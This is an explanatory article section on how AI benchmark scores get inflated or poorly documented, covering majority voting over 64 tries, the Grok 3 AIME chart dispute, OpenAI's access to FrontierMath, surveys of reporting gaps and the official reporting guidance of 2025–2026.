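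Giving a model tools can be enough to reverse a ranking. According to Scientific American, xAI's Grok 4 reportedly scored 25.4% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by nearly 1,000 experts. It scored 38.6% with tools and 44.4% in a version that uses several AI agents. Google's Gemini Pro scored 26.9% with tools. Grok 4 therefore led Gemini by 11.7 points when both used tools, but its score without tools was 1.5 points below Gemini's score with them.

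The Canadian innovation department's guide, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, also asks for margins of error and conflicts of interest.

### One try or sixty-four

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a two-option question 60% of the time. It tries 64 times, and the evaluator accepts whichever answer gets more than half of the votes. If the errors are independent, the chance that the right answer wins is

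P = Σ C(64, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(64−k), summed from k = 33 to 64

where C(64, k) is the number of ways to pick k tries out of 64. The result is about 93%. The model knows no more than it did on the first try, but voting has removed most of its random errors.

Voting doesn't help every model. If a model is right 40% of the time on such a question, the correct answer wins the vote only about 4% of the time. If half of a test's questions are of the 60% kind and half of the 40% kind, voting lowers the average score from 50% to about 49%. Errors may also not be independent across tries. A model that always gets the same 60% of questions right will score 60% however many tries it gets. A reader therefore can't convert a 64-try score into a single-try score without more data.

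Voting helps more when there are many possible wrong answers. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If a model gives the right answer on 40% of its tries and no single wrong answer on more than 10%, then in 64 tries the right answer should get about 26 votes and no wrong answer more than about 6.

Some evaluators count a question as solved if any of several attempts is right. By that rule, a model with a 5% chance of answering correctly on each independent try would succeed 96% of the time in 64 tries. This may be a fair measure when a program can check every attempt, as in some coding work, but it is misleading for a user who can't tell which of the 64 answers is correct.

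In February 2025, xAI announced that Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini had beaten OpenAI's models on that year's AIME. Their top scores, 93.3 and 90.8, came from voting over 64 tries, according to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025). An OpenAI employee objected that xAI's chart left out the 64-try score of OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Tech Edition (2025) reported that both Grok models scored below o3-mini-high on first attempts alone, and that Grok 3 also scored slightly below OpenAI's older o1 at a medium computing setting.

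Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied, "We just used the same method you guys used", as quoted in LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading*. OpenAI had published charts that critics could call misleading, but Tech Edition noted that these mainly compared OpenAI's own models with one another. Mixing methods in such charts can exaggerate a company's progress, while in xAI's chart it put a competitor in the wrong place. An independent researcher then drew a fuller chart with 64-try scores for nearly every model. xAI should have published that comparison if it wanted to use voting.

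### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. In December, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with 2.0% for the previous best model. Epoch AI had not disclosed in its original announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. It then named OpenAI as a partner but did not explain what OpenAI could see. Epoch AI explained this in January 2025, after public criticism, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a planned held-out set.

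Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this either. Most of the more than 60 contributors believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to a forum post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI acknowledged that its contract would have allowed it to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company.

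OpenAI's access to the answers does not show that it used them to raise its score. OpenAI staff denied training on the problems or using them to guide o3's development. But Epoch AI confirmed in the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the agreement not to train on them was only verbal, and one commenter urged Epoch AI to get it in writing. Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* quotes a comment by Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, saying that Epoch AI had not yet verified the 25% result. At that point, readers had to rely on OpenAI for both the score and the assurance that it had not used the problems to raise it.

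Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to publish such agreements without being asked. It was also preparing 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. This is a real but limited improvement, because a developer with the statements could pay mathematicians to solve them. With only 50 problems, a score of 25% also has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the held-out set could reveal only large inflation of the main score.

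Other developers remained at a disadvantage. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the commissioned problems and publish the result, but it can't share the questions or answers with anyone else unless OpenAI agrees in writing.

### Surveys of reporting practice

The FrontierMath agreement became public because people asked about it. Surveys give a better idea of what evaluators and developers report routinely.

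*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024. It links gaming directly to poor documentation. Small changes in a prompt or its formatting can alter a score considerably, and a developer that doesn't publish its setup can choose the most favourable one without anyone noticing. The researchers selected papers that mainly criticise benchmarks, so their review can't show how common each fault is.

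Anka Reuel and others examined 24 leading language-model benchmarks in 2024. Only 4 supplied scripts for replicating the results, and no more than 10 ran several evaluations or reported statistical significance. In October 2024, Zhang and others found that developers had reported the overlap between training and test data for only 9 of 30 models.

Disclosing even the end date of a model's training data would help readers spot overlap between that data and the test questions. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. It regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021, but none of those added later. It had most likely memorised the older ones.

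In June 2026, Reuel, Chim and colleagues published a much larger count in *Evaluation Cards*. They combined public databases and leaderboards into one collection of 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, then checked whether each record included the minimum information needed to repeat the test. For an ordinary benchmark, this was the maximum answer length and the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. For tests of agents, the record also had to include the agent software, the evaluation plan and the evaluation's limits.

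| What Reuel and colleagues checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Results missing at least one required setting | 96.5% |
| Results missing the temperature | 93.9% |
| Agent results missing the evaluation plan and limits | 100% |
| Model–benchmark pairs with a score from only one party | 98.2% |
| Required settings present, developers' own reports | 0.0% |
| Required settings present, outside evaluators' reports | 16.6% |

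The last two rows cover 180 cases in which a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a score for the same model and benchmark. The zero reflects only what reached the databases. A developer may have published the temperature in a long technical report from which somebody copied only the score. The table therefore measures how much a reader can learn from the usual public sources, not how much developers disclose in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models.

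The required settings are also a low standard because they don't include the number of attempts or the number of variants tried. A mathematics test score obtained by voting over 64 attempts could therefore pass the check without any mention of voting.

When several organisations tested the same model in nominally the same way, their scores often disagreed. In 94 of 181 such groups of results, the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold that Reuel and colleagues set. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for the size of the test. Unless the organisations disclose their test settings, nobody can tell whether the rest come from different prompts, different effort or an inflated claim.

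### Official guidance and its status

Most of the official guidance on reporting scores is voluntary, and much of it was still in draft in late 2026.

In the United States, NIST published a first draft of its guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The list of news from NIST's AI centre in early December did not mention a final version. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends that evaluators document what a benchmark measures, report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond the test. The draft also treats the decision whether to allow internet access during a test as especially important.

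NIST is drafting templates for public documentation of models and datasets. It will submit the final text to a US standards committee, which may propose it to the international bodies ISO and IEC (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*). The draft uses "shall" only for what a developer must do to claim that it follows the document. The draft covers a model's architecture and parameters, but not the complete system around the model. This is a significant gap for benchmark scores, because an agent's result can depend heavily on its tools and software.

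*Best Practice* (2026) is finished guidance for outside evaluators, published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its most useful rule for detecting gaming is that evaluators who adjust a test as they go, for example by rewriting prompts that a model misunderstands, should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers could then see how many setups the evaluators tried before they got the reported score.

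The network accepts that different models may need different prompts if the aim is to measure the most each can do, but it insists that evaluators grade all the answers by the same criteria. Its guidance does not cover how to interpret results or tests of agents, where the setup matters most.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more legal weight. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. As the network notes, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible, to support the conclusions drawn from them (internal validity) and to produce results that hold outside the test (external validity). The chapter is about assessing the dangers of models that could pose systemic risks, so it does not regulate, for example, a mathematics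 score in a launch post.

Researchers have proposed many checklists, including Model Cards for models, BenchmarkCards for benchmarks and Eval Factsheets for evaluations. Reuel and colleagues observe that most remain proposals, and that developers have been slow to adopt forms they have to fill in by hand. Their own system fills in the fields from existing databases and shows readers which ones are empty, but it can't recover facts that a developer never published.

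### The limits of disclosure

Disclosure is most useful when it lets readers redo a comparison. Once critics knew that xAI had used its model's most common answer from 64 tries, they could compare the models on equal terms. A vague label, such as Meta's "experimental" for its Arena entry, helps much less.

Even a developer that discloses everything has a reason to inflate its scores, because many people will see the chart without reading the notes. Disclosure may also put an honest company at a disadvantage. Suppose two developers each test 27 variants and only one reports it. Readers will discount that developer's score but not the other's, unless they suspect the other of hiding similar testing. They have little reason to suspect this when nearly every result lacks basic details. A rule that applied to all developers would remove the disadvantage, as would a leaderboard that displayed the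 number of variants beside each score, which Arena's does not.

Developers can also report truthfully but selectively, for example by fully describing their method for ten benchmarks and leaving out five on which their model did badly. Other sciences address this with preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the results. Reuel and colleagues included a field for preregistration in their records, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

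When a model runs only on its developer's servers, outsiders can check few of the developer's statements about how a score was obtained. They can repeat a test if they know the settings, but the developer may have changed the model since, and they can't see how many variants the developer tried or what the training data contained. An auditor with access to internal records could confirm such facts without publishing them. ISED suggests a similar arrangement for sensitive details, in which developers publish some information and share more with trusted bodies such as governments.

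Disclosure also has to leave out the test questions. ISED argues that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce contamination substantially, because developers can use the released questions to generate similar training examples. Evaluators can still disclose how they wrote and checked the hidden questions, and who has seen them. In the FrontierMath case, the missing information was who had access, and publishing it would not have revealed any of the problems.

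Little evidence shows that disclosure changes developers' behaviour. Epoch AI promised to be more open after the criticism of FrontierMath, and Arena rewrote its rules after the audit by Singh and colleagues. In both cases the benchmark's operator responded after outsiders exposed a practice, but neither case shows that a model developer began to tune less for tests.

xAI's later conduct offers a weak hint of change. Its launch page for Grok 4.6 in August 2026 had a table of ten benchmarks in which rivals held the best score on seven, according to the blog post Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026). This was a less flattering comparison than the Grok 3 chart, but the earlier criticism may have had nothing to do with it. A footnote explained that the rivals' figures were the best of their self-reported or publicly available results, so they could still come from different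 setups. A better test would compare developers' public scores with their scores on held-out questions before and after a disclosure rule took effect. If the rule reduced gaming, the gap between the two should shrink.
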